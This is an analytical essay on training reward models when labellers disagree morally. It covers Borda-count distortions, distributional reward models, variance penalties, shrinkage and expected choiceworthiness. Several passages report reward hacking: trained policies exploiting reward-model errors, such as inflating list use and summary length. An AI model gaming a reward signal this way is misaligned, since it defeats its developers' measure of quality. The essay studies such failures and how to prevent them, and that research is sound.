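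A ranking by Borda count can differ from a ranking by average value. Suppose the two groups in the bereavement example now answer without noise. Reply A beats C every time, and B beats each of them half the time. The Borda counts, averaged over the other two replies, are 0.75 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.25 for C. Now add two dull letters, worth 4 and 3.5 on both views. Welfare-minded labellers still put B first and honesty-minded labellers still put it last, so its count stays at 0.5. But C beats both new letters every time, so its count rises to (0 + 0.5 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.625. The reward model now ranks C above B, although nobody has changed their mind about either. Raising B's value on the welfare view from 7 to 70 would make no difference, because welfare-minded labellers already choose it every time.

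Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the same problem with a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most of its customers are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students, but the information matters enormously to a minority. The labels record how many people want the information but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. They also prove that no method can always recover even the order of the options' average values from such comparisons, however many there are. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) finds that direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the policy on labels without a separate reward model, also follows the Borda count.

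If hidden context adds independent, identically distributed noise to the value of every reply, then under mild conditions the model still ranks the replies correctly by average value. Careless mistakes may come close to meeting this condition. A moral view usually does not, because it changes the value of some replies but not others. In the example, the choice of moral view moves the value of B by 2 points in either direction and does not change A or C.

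Researchers have since tried to recover strength of preference from other information. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses the time people take to choose. Its model assumes that a person gathers evidence until the evidence reaches a boundary, which happens sooner when the preference is strong. In simulations and on real choices between earlier and later rewards, estimates of the average preference from choices and times together were as good as those from a method that was given the boundary. Estimates from choices alone had a persistent bias. Using response times addresses the Pell Grant problem, but it yields an average across people and does not identify the separate groups. With long replies, response times would also depend on how fast people read.

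### A distribution of values for each reply

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proposed a way to detect hidden context. Their distributional preference learning gives each reply a distribution of possible values. One version uses a distribution head with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version assigns probabilities to a row of evenly spaced values. Neither tries to measure uncertainty from limited data.

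The first test of the method used simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Every labeller valued each option below 0.8 at its own number. Half the labellers valued each option a from 0.8 upwards at 2a and the other half valued it at 0, so its average value was still a. The standard model's scores closely followed the Borda count, which ranks option 0.9 equal to option 0.4. The distributional model correctly gave the disputed options a large spread.

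The second test used a public dataset from Anthropic in which people had labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model's training data did not show which half a comparison came from. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured hidden context with r², the share of variation in value that the replies themselves account for. In the mean-and-spread version, r² was 0.89 for helpfulness labels alone, 0.77 for harmlessness labels alone and 0.53 for the two combined. In the other version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 respectively. Both versions gave a lower r² for the combined labels, but a value of 0.53 came from the combined labels in one version and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. An r² value can therefore reveal mixed objectives only when compared with the value for an unmixed dataset.

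They also tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined labels scored the harmful reply higher than the safe one for 25.1 per cent of the prompts. In the evenly spaced version, scoring each reply by the bottom 1 per cent of its distribution reduced the rate from 32.1 to 13.4 per cent, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2 per cent.

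The method cannot separate noise from values because, like the distribution heads described earlier, it puts labellers' slips and differences in their values into one spread. Its formula also treats the two replies' scores as independent draws, although one labeller's values affect both. It cannot determine the size of the spread from a single pair. Labels that favour one reply 70 per cent of the time fit mean scores 1 point apart with a combined spread of 1.9 just as well as mean scores 10 points apart with a combined spread of 19. Only the pattern across many pairs can narrow down the size.

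### Attempts to sort slips from values

Since the labels alone leave so much open, some researchers start from the task. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and signal as disagreement that arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experience. They adopt a scale with three kinds of task:

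- In manifest tasks, such as counting the words in a document, there is one right answer and disagreement is noise.
- In latent pattern tasks, such as saying what an unclear image shows, guidelines can define the task well, but some reasonable disagreement remains.
- In latent projective tasks, such as identifying sexist language, people rely on their own background and beliefs, and disagreement is mostly signal.

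To reduce noise, they recommend pilot studies, training, clear instructions and short sessions. They also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake. In one study of television violence, researchers wrote rules so precise that their labellers agreed closely, but the rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

These rules classify tasks, but a developer has to deal with individual labels. Even when a task is projective, such as choosing the better letter of condolence, a labeller can click the wrong button. A manifest question, such as whether reply B mentions the visit to the doctor, could help identify mistakes. If a labeller says it does when it doesn't, they have misread the letter, and their preference label is suspect whatever their values are.

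Another way to find label errors is to check preferences against grades. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* grades replies as good, normal or bad, and counts a label as an error if the preferred reply has the lower grade. Fewer than 0.1 per cent of its samples contained such a contradiction. This is far below the estimates of faulty labels mentioned earlier, which ran to nearly half, but it counts something much narrower. For general requests, the language model GPT-4o supplied the grades, with some manual correction, so the figure measures how well those grades fit the preferences. A careless choice between two good replies would not count as an error. The paper uses "disagreement" only for cases where annotators prefer the same reply but differ about how much better it is. Neither category covers the case where 30 per cent of annotators firmly oppose a reply that the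 other 70 per cent favour.

Asking annotators for their reasons may better separate error from genuine disagreement. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as a misunderstood instruction. It cites an analysis by Zhang and co-workers of two preference datasets in which more than 30 per cent of examples contained disagreement. Pure error accounted for fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is right, treating all disagreement as noise would mostly discard genuine differences, though these include differences of taste and interpretation as well as moral ones.

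*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) studies HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 online posts that three people each labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. Annotators also highlighted the words that justified their choice, which provides a partial record of their reasons. Of the test posts with disagreement, 42.6 per cent divided annotators only between "hateful" and "offensive". On these posts, pairs who chose different labels highlighted largely the same words, with an average overlap of 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. This is good evidence that most of them had read the post properly. They may still have been confused about where the instructions draw the line, and some disagreements may be slips, which are likely to fall between neighbouring categories.

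Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post cannot distinguish different thresholds from noise, because a 2–1 split may mean that one person misread the post. One label each from three hundred people would measure the split more precisely, as in the opening example, but would not show its cause. Having the same people label the post again would help, and so would information about the annotators, since random mistakes should not correlate with religion or age.

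Asking people to judge each reply separately can reveal things that a forced choice hides. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark each of three replies to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three participants judged each of 107 prompts. For 79 per cent of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two replies, which Chua and colleagues interpret as evidence that several answers are valid within different cultural frames. But participants accepted 65 per cent of all replies. If each had accepted replies at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The 79 per cent figure is therefore not evidence for the cultural interpretation, and the participants' written justifications are better evidence. The study shows that people often accept more than one reply, and a forced choice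 between two acceptable replies may reveal little about a person's values.

A model can predict disagreement without explaining it. In *Will Annotators Disagree?*, Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) trained models to flag arguments whose underlying values annotators would identify differently. Their best model reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.80, against 0.51 for random guessing. They count an argument as subjective if even one annotator differs from the rest, so a single annotator's mistake is enough to earn that label. A developer could use such a model to decide where to collect repeated labels, but not to determine what the disagreement is about.

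### Disagreement is not moral uncertainty

Even if a developer could remove every slip and misunderstanding, the remaining differences in values would not be the same as moral uncertainty, because people who disagree may each be certain of their own view. Homayounirad and colleagues cite research on "naïve realism", the tendency of people to regard their own views as objectively correct and opposing views as biased. People can therefore disagree most about the questions on which they individually have the least doubt.

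Labellers can also agree while being uncertain. A hundred labellers might each have a credence of 0.51 that the white lie is permissible. If each reports the answer they think more likely, all hundred labels agree, and they agree again when the labellers repeat the task. Neither an ensemble nor the repeated-label test would detect any uncertainty. Even labellers who are unanimous and confident may be wrong, as large majorities have been about slavery.

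The moral uncertainty in this setting is the designer's, because the designer has to decide. Labels can give the designer reason to be more or less confident in a moral view, but their spread does not measure how confident the designer should be.

### Reading credences off population shares

Designers still need a source for the credences, and a common proposal is to take them from the population, so that a view held by 70 per cent of people gets a credence of 0.7. Ecoffet and Lehman allow for this, as do Szabo and Modgil.

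Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do something similar in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, with language models as the judges. For each of 42,501 everyday dilemmas, several models rated how acceptable the conduct was under five moral theories. An algorithm treated the ratings as noisy readings of a hidden yes-or-no answer, gave more weight to models it estimated to be reliable, and returned a probability that the conduct was acceptable. This probability has the form of a credence but measures agreement among the models. Yuan and colleagues say that such dilemmas rarely have objectively correct answers, and that they aim for coherence rather than correctness.

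Designers can measure shares and outsiders can check them, whereas a designer's own credences may be little more than personal opinion. Using shares also stops a few engineers from imposing their morality on millions of users. Xu and colleagues go further and treat human variation as worth preserving for its own sake. One measure they propose is how closely the distribution of a model's answers matches that of people's answers.

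But this is an argument about who should have a say. It supports using shares as voting weights, which should behave differently from credences. If a philosopher found a decisive objection to the majority's view, a designer who understood it should immediately lower their credence in that view, but the majority's voting weight would stay the same until people changed their minds.

Another argument is that other people's judgements are evidence about what is right. They plausibly are, but that does not make the credence equal to the share. Suppose a hundred people judge independently, each has a 60 per cent chance of being right, and they split 70 to 30. A designer who started with even odds should then favour the majority's answer by 1.5⁴⁰ to 1, or about 11 million to 1. The evidence would be far weaker if the hundred people took their opinions from a few common sources. It would be strange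 to settle a moral question by trusting one person chosen at random, but a designer who did so would, for example, be right to use the share as the credence.

Shares also depend heavily on who is asked. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 per cent supported continued privileges for certain ethnic groups and 48 per cent supported equal treatment. Among Malay respondents, 73 per cent supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of respondents from East Malaysia supported equal treatment. A designer who recruited labellers from only one of these groups would get a very different credence, even though the moral arguments were the same. Outsiders often cannot check for this because major developers have published almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds since 2022, according to an analysis that Xu and colleagues cite.

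Preference labels record choices between replies, not moral views. With Bradley-Terry noise, labellers choose reply A over reply C 62 per cent of the time, although both moral views rank A higher. Turning that figure into credences of 0.62 and 0.38 would wrongly imply that the two views disagree about which reply is better.

A designer who wants to draw on other people's moral uncertainty could ask them for their credences. Suppose 70 per cent of people have a credence of 0.6 in the welfare view and the other 30 per cent have a credence of 0.1. If each person chooses between two views by voting for the one they find more likely, the welfare view gets 70 per cent of the votes, but people's average credence in it is only 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45.

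## What happens when the variance is subtracted from the reward

Once developers have a variance for each reply, they usually multiply it by a constant and subtract it from the reward. They do this because training searches for high scores, and the highest of many noisy scores are mostly overestimates. This is a good reason to mark down the fable (reply A), whose estimated value may be wrong, but not the letter that leaves out the fact (reply B), because the designer knows what that letter is worth on each moral view. A penalty on the combined variance lowers both rewards by the same amount.

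### Why the top score is too high

Suppose 100 replies are all worth exactly 5, and a reward model scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 2. The scores are right on average, but the largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score will be around 10. A developer who picks that reply and takes its score at face value will overestimate its worth by about 5.

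Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The Effective Altruism Forum's page *Optimizer's curse* quotes an example from the 2006 paper that introduced the term. If three options are all worth 0 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulations but confirmed that the overestimate shrinks as the options' true values move apart.

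*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the size of the effect when a system tests several changes to itself and keeps the best. With fresh test data, it is

average overestimate = (1 − h²) × σ × κ.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the measured scores, h² is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, and κ is the average maximum of as many standard normal draws as there are replies, about 2.5 for 100. If all 100 replies are equally good, h² is 0 and the overestimate is 5. If their true values vary as much as the noise, with a standard deviation of 2, then σ is 2.8 and h² is 0.5. The top reply then scores 7.1 points above average, and half of that is error.

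Even a single candidate can produce an overestimate. Suppose a change makes a system worse by 1 point, the test's error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the developer keeps the change only if it appears to help. The developer will keep it 16 per cent of the time, and in those cases the test will overstate its value by about 1.5 points on average.

Reward training favours overestimates too, although more gradually than picking the top score does. It multiplies a reply's probability by e^(r/β), and this multiplier grows more from an error upwards than it shrinks from an equal error downwards. When β is 2, an error of +2 multiplies a reply's weight by 2.7 and an error of −2 multiplies it by 0.37, which average to about 1.5. For a reply with true value v and a normal error with variance σ², the average multiplier is

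e^((v + σ²/(2β)) / β).

On average, noise therefore increases the reply's weight by as much as adding σ²/(2β) points to its reward would. For reply A, which has a variance of 4, this is 1 point. Subtracting σ²/(2β) from the noisy score cancels the increase, which is a good argument for penalising noise.

### No overestimate when the values are known

Now suppose the 100 replies are all letters like reply B, worth 7 on the welfare view and 3 on the honesty view, with no noise. Each has a mean of 5, so the highest mean is also 5. If the designer picked one and then learned which view was right, its value would be either 7 or 3, which average 5 under the designer's credences. Because there are no errors for selection to favour, noise gives no reply any extra weight.

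Moral disagreement can still create noise if a developer samples it badly. Suppose reply B's score is the average rating from ten labellers, drawn at random from a population split evenly between the two views. If seven of them happen to be welfare-minded, the score will be 5.8. This sampling noise has a variance of 4/10 = 0.4, so the typical error is 0.63 points, and more labellers would shrink it. Anyone who picks the highest of many such scores will favour letters that happened to get sympathetic raters. However, a penalty equal to the full moral variance of 4 would be ten times the variance of this noise. An error in the designer's credences would distort the means in a similar way, but the moral variance does not measure that error either.

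### Shrinkage as the remedy for noise

The standard remedy for the optimizer's curse is shrinkage, which pulls each noisy estimate towards a prior average. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on automatic improvement of prompts, uses the usual formula:

corrected value = μ + b(y − μ), with b = τ² / (τ² + s²).

Here y is the measured value, μ is the average for comparable options, τ² is the variance of their true values and s² is the noise variance. If the 100 replies have true values and errors that both have a standard deviation of 2, then b is 0.5. The top reply's apparent lead over the average shrinks from 7.1 points to 3.5, which on average matches its true lead. If the replies are all equally good, τ² is 0 and every score moves to μ.

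In the data *SAGE* analyses, true effects had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, and the measurements had a typical error of 3.05 points. This makes b about 0.28. With an average effect of 1.02 per cent, a prompt change that appeared to improve results by 5 per cent would count as an improvement of only 2.1 per cent.

A variance penalty can only lower a score, whereas shrinkage also raises scores that are below the average for their kind. Suppose τ² is 4 for unfamiliar letters, so that b is again 0.5. If such letters are worth 3 on average, reply A's measured 5 shrinks to 4, but if they are worth 6 on average, it rises to 5.5. The two methods also differ when every reply has the same noise variance. A penalty then subtracts the same amount from every score, which has no effect on training. Shrinkage with b = 0.5 halves the gaps between scores, which has the same effect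 as doubling β.

The right correction also depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that, in randomised experiments, the best correction for estimating the winner's value accurately differs from the best one for limiting the loss from choosing the wrong option.

If 5 is already the best estimate of reply A's reward after shrinkage, a further penalty no longer corrects a known overestimate. It can still be sensible, because the noise model may be wrong and training tends to find the replies for which it is wrong. Shrinkage has nothing to correct for reply B, so a penalty on its moral variance makes sense only if the designer is averse to moral risk, meaning they would give up some average value to avoid doing badly on any one moral view.

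### A formula for the penalised reward

Hahami and colleagues derive a penalty from a worst-case argument. Let p be the distribution of possible rewards for a reply. Imagine an opponent who can replace p with any distribution Q to make the average reward as low as possible, but who must pay β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of Q from p. The penalised reward is the lowest total the opponent can reach:

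penalised reward = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β × KL(Q, p)].

To solve this, let M be the average of e^(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution that multiplies each probability in p by e^(−r/β) / M. Taking logarithms gives r = −β log M − β log(Q*/p). Substituting this for r turns the expression in brackets into

β × KL(Q, Q*) − β log M.

A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The opponent therefore does best by choosing Q*, which leaves

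penalised reward = −β log(average of e^(−r/β)).

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the average of e^(−r/β) is e^(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the formula becomes

penalised reward = μ − σ²/(2β).

This is the same amount that would cancel the extra weight from noise, although the reasoning is different. For distributions that are not normal, the exact formula has more terms. The first depends on skew, so a long tail of low values reduces the reward further.

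Three earlier rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) proposed using the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a constant λ times the variance.

- The mean is the limit for very large β. Changing p costs the opponent so much that Q stays equal to p.
- The minimum is the limit as β approaches 0. Changing p costs almost nothing, so the opponent puts all the probability on the lowest score.
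- The mean minus λ times the variance is the normal case, with λ = 1/(2β). Coste and colleagues chose λ separately.

In this derivation, β controls both how far training can move the policy and the size of the opponent's penalty. Hahami and colleagues use one β for simplicity but say the two values could differ. The choice matters because a variance of 4 lowers the reward by 1 point when β is 2 and by 20 points when β is 0.1.

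Uncertainty can even raise the reward. Hahami and colleagues also average the multiplier e^(r/β) over p, which gives a reward of β log(average of e^(r/β)), or μ + σ²/(2β) when r is normally distributed. They prefer the penalty because they want to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors. Averaging the original training objective over p leaves only the mean reward, with no bonus or penalty, because the objective is linear in the reward. The mathematics alone therefore does not determine whether uncertainty should count against a reply. Estimation noise is a reason to penalize variance because training exploits errors, but when the variance reflects moral uncertainty, the reason has to come from the designer's attitude to moral risk.

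### The three letters with a penalty

When β is 2, the normal form subtracts a quarter of the variance. Reply C is the short, plain one. The results for the three letters are as follows.

| Variance in the penalty | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | A and B |
| Noise only | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | B |
| Moral only | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | A |
| Lumped | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | C |

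If the three replies were equally likely before training, the lumped penalty would raise the probability of reply C from 28 to 39 per cent. A penalty on noise alone would give reply B 42 per cent, and a penalty on moral variance alone would give reply A 42 per cent. Under the lumped penalty, reply C scores highest whenever β is below 4, because the penalty on the other two then exceeds their half-point lead.

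Reply B's two possible values do not form a normal distribution, so its reward of 4 is an approximation. The exact formula gives −2 × log(0.5 × e^(−3.5) + 0.5 × e^(−1.5)) = 4.13. The approximation gets much worse as β falls. When β is 0.1, it gives reply B a reward of −15, although the reply's value is at least 3 under both moral views. The exact formula gives 3.07. Both results also depend on where the zero point is set for each moral view, which the view's ranking of replies does not determine.

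The minimum rule gives reply B a 3 whatever the size of the ensemble, but reply A's score depends on how many models there are. If the models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the lowest of ten scores averages about 1.9 and the lowest of a hundred averages about 0. Adding models would therefore steadily lower the fable's score without any new evidence against it.

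In a moral dispute, the imaginary opponent in effect changes the designer's credences. With β at 2, the opponent raises the probability of the honesty view from 0.5 to 0.88 for reply B. For a frank letter worth 3 on the welfare view and 7 on the honesty view, it instead raises the probability of the welfare view to 0.88. Both letters score 4.13, below reply C's 4.5.

No credences in the two views would make reply C the best of these three letters. If the credence in the welfare view is c, reply B is worth 3 + 4c and the frank letter is worth 7 − 4c, so one of them is always worth at least 5. A policy that sent each of those two letters half the time would average 5 on both views. The penalty is calculated for one reply at a time, so it leaves out the negative covariance between them. A designer who is strongly averse to moral risk in each individual letter might still choose reply C, but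 that aversion would be the only reason to choose it.

### Eight against two

Hahami and colleagues illustrate their formula with an ensemble of ten reward models. Eight give a suspect reply a high reward and two give it a low one. Suppose the eight score it 7 and the two score it 3. The mean is 6.2 and, if these ten scores are the whole distribution, the variance is 2.56.

| Rule | Penalised reward, β = 2 | Penalised reward, β = 0.25 |
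|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Exact formula | 5.35 | 3.40 |
| Mean minus variance/(2β) | 5.56 | 1.08 |
| Minimum | 3 | 3 |

With the smaller β, the variance rule gives a reward well below every model's score. Hahami and colleagues point this out in their own example and note that no distribution over the ensemble's scores could justify such a low reward.

Whether the two low scores should have this much influence depends on what caused them. If the split is noise, the reply may be full of padding that only two models happened to learn to recognise. Caution is then reasonable until there are enough labels to resolve the split, because a policy trained on the mean can exploit an error that most of the models share.

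Suppose instead that eight models learned from welfare-minded labellers and two from honesty-minded ones. The mean of 6.2 is then the average value for a designer with a credence of 0.2 in the honesty view, but the penalty gives that view a weight above 0.2. When β is 2, the opponent's distribution puts 65 per cent of the probability on the two low scores. Under the minimum rule, a low score from either honesty-trained model is enough to make the reward low.

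This extra influence applies only to objections. If all ten models scored the reply 7 and two changed to 3, the exact formula would reduce its reward by 1.65 points. If all ten scored it 3 and two changed to 7, the reward would rise by only 0.38. A designer might want to protect minorities from replies they find seriously wrong, but the same formula reduces a minority's influence when it values a reply highly, as with the information about grants for low-income students in the earlier example.

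Hahami and colleagues do not say what caused the split in their example. Their formula takes a distribution of rewards as given, so it returns the same number whether the split comes from estimation noise or moral uncertainty.

### What the experiments tested

Experiments show that ensembles and penalties can reduce reward hacking, but none of the experiments below penalized variance that came from real people's moral disagreements.

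Coste and colleagues used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the "gold" standard for the quality of replies. They used it to label pairs of replies and trained five much smaller reward models on those labels, each from a different random start. They used the ensemble of five either to pick the best of up to 12,500 replies or to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and measured success by the gold model's score.

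Using the ensemble to pick the best reply improved the final score by up to about 30 per cent over single reward models. When a quarter of the labels were flipped at random, the improvement reached about 75 per cent. All three rules, including the plain mean, produced gains of this size, so much of the benefit came from averaging. The minimum and the variance penalty helped most with flipped labels, where the plain mean eventually led to overoptimisation, in which the ensemble's score keeps rising while the gold score falls. The other two rules avoided this, though in reinforcement learning they also needed a small divergence penalty.

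Coste and colleagues flipped labels because human annotators typically agree only 60 to 75 per cent of the time. This treats human disagreement as random error. All five models learned from the same labels, which came from a single gold model, so the variance between them was estimation noise.

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes and trained five reward models from each. In one test, an ensemble of reward models picked the best of several summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared the chosen summary with one from the starting policy.

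| What picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average of five models with separate pretraining | 90% |
| Average of five models with shared pretraining | 87.3% |
| A single model | 85.3% |

None of these figures involves a variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation, which made little difference, and taking the minimum, which was generally worse. More cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller models on summaries. Separate pretraining helped more here than the choice of rule usually did.

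Even the more varied ensembles missed errors that all their members shared. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data were in list form, but the figure rose to roughly 50 per cent after training against an ensemble. Summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias leads to the policy that scores highest on the biased average. Every reward model for a task learned from the same pool of labels, so the spread between models was again estimation noise, whatever differences in values the labels contained.

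*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* more strongly discourages moving a reply's probability away from its starting value when the reward is uncertain, rather than lowering the reward itself. In *Towards Reliable Alignment*, a talk on the project, Gopalan (2024) describes the aim as not moving too far in directions where the reward model's estimates are uncertain. Noisy scores have less effect whether they are high or low, so the method resembles shrinkage more than a penalty.

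The paper's introductory example has three options, and the worst has the noisiest estimate. The starting policy picks each option equally often. Over 1,000 simulated sets of estimates, the chance of producing a policy worse than the starting one was 39 per cent with ordinary training and 0.15 per cent with the variance-aware method. Since 0.15 per cent of 1,000 is one and a half, the second figure presumably comes from a fitted curve rather than a count. The errors are random draws around fixed true rewards, so the only uncertainty in this example is estimation noise.

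The paper also reports tests with language models, with 80 policies trained with each method. For GPT-2 with an ensemble of ten reward models, the share of policies that did worse than the starting policy fell from 29 to 5 per cent. The method made the results more consistent, but average rewards were statistically indistinguishable between methods.

Other tests in the paper come closer to human disagreement. Language models were told to represent a "diverse" population judging the aesthetic value of a text, and to return a wider range of scores when people would disagree strongly. With one judge, the share of worse policies fell from 36 to 7 per cent, but with another it fell only from 48 to 41 per cent. The disagreement was simulated and concerned taste. The tests also drew the training reward at random from the range and defined the true reward as the midpoint of that range. By that definition,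 reply B's true reward would be 5, which contradicts both moral views.

Singha measures two sources of uncertainty separately and then penalises both. With the standard settings, the score of an action is

mean value / (1 + ensemble spread + annotator spread),

where each spread is a standard deviation. If we apply this to the letters, replies A and B each score 5/3 = 1.67, and reply C scores 4.5. The method has separate weights for the two spreads, so a developer could penalise only one of them, but the main experiments give them equal weight.

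In a small grid world, an agent could collect a misleading reward by entering a trap. Singha compared versions of the method by how often the agent entered the trap late in training.

| Uncertainty that reduced the score | Average trap visits |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 16.2 |
| Ensemble spread only | 4 |
| Annotator spread only | 9 |
| Both | 0 |

Measuring both spreads without letting them affect the score still left 13.5 visits. Each source clearly contributed something the other did not, but the three annotators were simulated. According to the paper's appendix, each reported the true reward plus random noise, and the third was five times as noisy in the trap as elsewhere, so the annotator spread marked the trap's location by design. People with different values might disagree just as much about a good action, and this method would steer the agent away from it. Division also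 makes uncertain actions look better when their values are negative, since an action worth −5 with a total spread of 2 would rise to −1.67.

Some penalties use a reply's distance from the starting policy's usual replies instead of disagreement. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found that replies that exploit a reward model tend to be far from the usual ones in the reward model's internal representation. They penalise that distance, and prove that this is equivalent to a form of pessimism about the reward. A fable would probably be far from the starting policy's usual letters of condolence, whereas reply B would be close to them however much people disagreed about it. In this example, a distance penalty would therefore work much like a penalty on noise alone. It would also penalise unusual replies that were excellent.

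## Maximising expected choiceworthiness under both kinds of uncertainty

Variance plays no part in the most widely discussed philosophical proposal for acting under moral uncertainty. A designer who follows it works out how good each option is on each moral view, averages those values with the credences as weights, and picks the option with the highest average. If c_m is the credence in view m and v_m(a) is the value of option a on that view, the designer maximises

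expected choiceworthiness of a = Σ c_m v_m(a).

The rule extends expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the orthodox response to uncertainty. Philosophers disagree about whether the theory can legitimately be extended to moral uncertainty, and those who accept the extension can still disagree about what to average.

### One average over noise and views

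A designer rarely knows an option's value on a view exactly and usually has only a noisy estimate. The natural procedure is to average over the noise within each view first, and then over the views:

Σ c_m E(V | m) = E(V).

Here E(V | m) is the option's average value if view m is right. The formula is the law of total expectation. Unlike the law of total variance, it has no extra term for disagreement between the views. In the bereavement example, the fable (reply A) might be worth 7 or 3 on either view, so the average over the four equally likely cases is (7 + 3 + 7 + 3) / 4 = 5. The letter that leaves out the fact (reply B) is worth 7 on the welfare view and 3 on the honesty view, which also averages 5. Whether a possible value of 3 comes from noise or from the honesty view makes no difference to the average.

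Replies A and B therefore tie at 5, ahead of the plain reply C at 4.5. Penalising the combined variance can put C first, so a designer cannot consistently accept both this rule and that penalty. But under this rule, combining the two kinds of uncertainty into one mean does no harm as long as three conditions hold.

The two views need a common scale, so that a point on one is worth as much as a point on the other. The weights must be the designer's credences in those views, so an ensemble's mean score is right only if its members learned from the two groups of labellers in those proportions. A single model trained on the groups' pooled choices would not work, because its scores are not averages of the views' values.

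Finally, the designer has to shrink the noisy estimates before averaging them, using only the noise variance. The two kinds of uncertainty can be safely merged only after this step. Suppose letters of condolence are worth 4 on average on both views, their true values have a variance of 4, and reply A's 5 is a raw measurement with a noise variance of 4. Because the two variances are equal, A's estimate shrinks halfway towards the average, to 4.5. Reply B has no noise, so it stays at 5. A designer who used the lumped variance in the formula would also shrink B to 4.5, mistakenly penalising moral disagreement.

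### The argument from ordinary risk

Speeding round a blind corner is wrong even though the driver will probably not hit anyone, because hitting someone would be very bad. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012), a post on an Oxford ethics blog, applies the same reasoning to moral questions. On this view, killing animals for food is reckless even for someone who thinks it is probably permissible, because if it is wrong, it is about as wrong as murder, and there is no correspondingly large moral benefit if it is permissible.

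Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives a general version of the argument before criticising it. Someone is 90 per cent sure that an act is a minor duty and 10 per cent sure that it is a grave wrong. Harman compares caution here to buying fire insurance, which is reasonable even for a homeowner who believes there will be no fire. If neglecting the duty is a loss of 1 point and committing the wrong is a loss of 50, the act has an expected loss of 0.1 × 50 = 5, and refraining has an expected loss of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

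In *'Along an imperfectly-lighted path'*, Sepielli (2010) objects that choosing the act most likely to be right ignores how severe a mistake would be. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2020) call the view that both probabilities and magnitudes matter "comparativism". They argue first for this view and then for maximising expected choiceworthiness in particular.

The second step needs its own argument, because someone could accept that a small chance of a grave wrong matters and still think that moral risk should count for less than factual risk, or for more. The driver's case supports taking moral stakes into account, but it does not show that we should do so by multiplying them by credences and adding the results.

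In *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting* (2017), Sepielli gives a reason for taking credences into account that does not depend on analogies. A person who wants to do what there is most reason to do, but doesn't know which act that is, can only make the best attempt at it. Advice to follow whichever moral view is true leaves this person as uncertain as before, so a usable standard must depend on how probable the different views are. This argument fits the designer's position well, since training needs a number for reply B and the designer can't derive one from the true view without knowing which view is true.

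A person may also be uncertain about how to handle moral uncertainty, which threatens a regress. Sepielli describes being torn between acting on the more probable view, which favours one act, and weighing the stakes, which favours another. He thinks the two methods often converge on the same act when they are used to settle this doubt. Suppose each method gives its preferred act 10 points and the other act −10, and he has a credence of 0.9 in weighing the stakes. The act favoured by weighing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and choosing the more probable method leads to the same act. Sepielli admits that convergence is harder to reach with many acts and many methods. A reward model has to score thousands of replies, so its designer cannot rely on convergence.

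### The case against treating them alike

Hedden (2016) argues in *Does mite make right?* that the reasons for having a theory of factual uncertainty do not carry over to moral uncertainty. Ordinary facts may be inaccessible even in principle, and innocent ignorance of them is an excuse. He argues that moral facts, by contrast, are accessible in principle.

Yet accessibility in principle may not help much when a decision is due. Mathematical facts are also accessible in principle, but an engineer who must approve a bridge today and cannot tell whether a formula in the design is correct still has good reason to add a safety margin.

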